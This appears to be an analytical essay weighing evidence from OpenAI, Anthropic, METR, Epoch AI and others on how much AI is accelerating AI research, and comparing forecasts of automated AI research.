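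The growth rate is also a poor basis for a forecast. If agent use kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while the world's AI chip capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Much of the recent growth probably comes from researchers taking up agents for the first time and from OpenAI giving them a larger share of its chips, and neither can continue for long at this rate.

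### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks of two to four hours, and in October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. The ratio of completed to uncompleted tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85, or 2.9-fold, in seven months. In METR's eight-parameter model from February, the ratio of automated to unautomated work would take 14 months to rise 2.9-fold at its starting rate.

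This is evidence for a faster forecast than METR's, but only for short tasks. The share in METR's model covers all AI research, including projects that take months. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. The success rate overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, and understates it if they have started giving them harder tasks.

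Longer tasks often still needed people. In OpenAI's September data, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

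The weak areas matter most. For example, if research consisted of equal amounts of these two kinds of work and agents did their share instantly, people would be left with 48% of the original work, so research could be at most 2.1 times as fast. If agents became perfect at monitoring, the limit would rise to 2.7. If they instead became as good at inference code as they are at monitoring, it would rise to 4.8.

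### More experiments on more chips

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level in August 2026 since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI says the number rose along with the use of Codex, its coding agent. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over those 19 months. If it had only kept pace with the world's total chip capacity, it would have grown more than sixfold. Researchers with six times the compute would run more experiments even without agents.

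To separate the two effects, OpenAI could publish the number of experiments per unit of compute, grouped by experiment size. A rise in that number would suggest that agents were helping researchers design experiments that needed less compute or end failing ones sooner. It could also mean that researchers had switched to smaller, less informative experiments.

An interruption in OpenAI's research is weak evidence of how scarce chips are. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra, its newest model, because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these chips, and that total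 use fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments they wanted to run. If every chip is already busy, extra agents can help researchers get more out of the computation used for experiments, but can't increase the total. One week of data on one kind of training can't show how much more researchers could get.

### What Anthropic measured

*When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

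Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times the code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's total output. For example, if coding was a third of research and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, eight times the code raises output by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. If researchers also spend all the time they save on other work, they can do 1.5 times as much of it, and the factor rises to 2.6.

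Kwa's conclusion depends on AI-written code being as good and as concise, line for line, as code written before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him. Some of the extra code may also be worth less because nobody would have paid a person to write it. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

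In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In a trial by METR in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) ran a new study with later tools, but developers were reluctant to include tasks they might have to do without AI. Leaving out the tasks where AI helped most would hide some of the speed-up. METR (2026) also ran a survey in which people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because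 they had the trial in mind. METR (2026) also criticised the small sample and question framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in a February 2026 risk report.

Even an accurate figure for output per person would overstate the effect on AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making staff work four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. This implies that the speed of progress is proportional to the speed of labour raised to the power of about 0.4. Redwood Research's best guess was that staff actually worked 1.55 times as fast, which by the same rule would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

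Anthropic's controlled tests avoid the problems of self-reporting but cover narrower skills. In one test, which has a fixed goal and an automatic score, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

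Another test comes closer to measuring research taste. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

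The moments were chosen to be unfavourable to the researchers. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% are typical of the two kinds of case, a model would beat the person more than half of the time only if over two thirds of the person's steps were detours. The rise from 51% to 64% is still interesting because research taste matters so much in the AI Futures Model, but with so few cases, the rise is only about twice its standard error.

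Anthropic has also tested agents on a whole research project. The agents had to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. They worked in parallel and could share their findings. A method scored 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

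*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic published in September. The 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because it is a share of the company's research, while OpenAI's figure is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

### Whether capability has jumped or bent

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI capability for a break in trend. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a straight line, two separate lines and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It compared the curves by fitting each one to the data up to a certain date and checking how well it predicted the next six months, then moving the date forward and repeating the test.

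Three of the measures had accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The second line starts higher and is two to three times as steep, so capability jumped and began growing faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. But several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

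The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have recently focused training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration in the other measures might not extend to work that is harder to check.

Epoch AI links the 2024 break to longer thinking and more reinforcement learning, so the break does not show that growing numbers of AI systems doing research had begun to speed up progress. A forecaster who sees a break like this still has to find out what caused it.

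METR's time horizons have also grown faster than they used to. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that they had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that they later grew about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer expand so quickly.

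The choice of models can make such a trend look quite different. Anthropic illustrates the acceleration with Claude Opus 3, which could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could do 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6, which could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Time horizons doubled every 2.7 months between the first two models and every four months between the last two, so progress was very fast in both years but slower in the second.

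The test is also running out of difficult tasks. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what it could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a test has few long tasks, one or two of them can change a model's score sharply. A forecaster could then mistake the change for a jump in capability, or miss a real jump.

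The most detailed outside check took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

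Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details behind that conclusion. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

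METR offers two possible reasons why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts capability 0.9 years ahead of the old trend. By AI Impacts' measure, that is much less than the five-year jump in computer chess. It could be a small one-time jump or the first year of a lasting increase in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos, with no other change in pace. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Another year of data would provide a clearer test. In October 2027, capability should still be about 0.9 years ahead of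 the old trend if Mythos was a single step, or about 1.8 years ahead if the pace has nearly doubled permanently.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Redwood Research's conversion, that would require slightly more than a fourfold gain in labour. Either AI had sped up Anthropic's staff that much by October, or progress responds more strongly to labour than Redwood Research assumed.

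Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. That analysis would be especially useful for setting the compute limit in a forecast.

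Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a "dramatic acceleration" in its safety rules, so small differences around a factor of two matter to it. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI had not yet sped up its research twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

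All of these ratios assume that equal steps on an index represent equal gains in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale has this property. Equal steps on a thermometer represent equal differences in temperature, but a small rise in a benchmark score might represent a large gain in ability, or a large rise a small gain. If a point near the top of Anthropic's index represents a smaller gain than a point lower down, the true acceleration is less than 1.9, and if it represents a larger gain, the acceleration is greater. The index still shows which of two models is better, but Lewis's objection applies to any claim about how much faster AI is improving.

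The combined revenue of several companies can also grow faster each year when no single company's growth has sped up. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the total revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same. Forecasters who use revenue to track AI progress therefore need to look at each company separately.

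### How the forecasts compare

METR's central estimate is well above some earlier expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's result doesn't clearly refute his forecast, since METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3.

Mowshowitz also thinks a twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. But the scenario's multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder in March 2027 applies only to software progress, not to AI progress overall. If software and compute each used to account for half of AI progress, and compute still contributes at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. So the figure to compare with AI 2027's multipliers is about 3, or 2.6 if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration.

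Forecasts of what happens next differ more. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a goal rather than a forecast.

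| Forecast | Milestone | Date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Nearly all of Anthropic's research automated | Plausibly by the end of 2027 | AI's share keeps growing as it has recently |
| Clark | AI fully trains its successor | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | AI keeps speeding up its own development |
| Redwood Research | Automated Coder | Median of 4 years away | AI has sped up labour by much less than Anthropic's staff believe |
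| METR's February model | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | The automated share rises fairly slowly with effective compute |

The forecasts differ in their milestones and in their assumptions about how to read the same evidence. Redwood Research would shorten its median forecast for the Automated Coder from 4 years to about 1.3 years if it believed that AI had really made Anthropic's staff four times as fast.

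Todd's extrapolation depends on whether AI can take over the rest of the research as quickly as it took over the first part. Favaro and Clark give two reasons why it might. Most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. AI could also acquire research taste, just as it learned to explain jokes.

As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public service, leaving people to catch the rest. If people's share of reviewing shrinks only as fast as AI learns to do this kind of checking, a forecast based on how much code AI writes will give too early a date.
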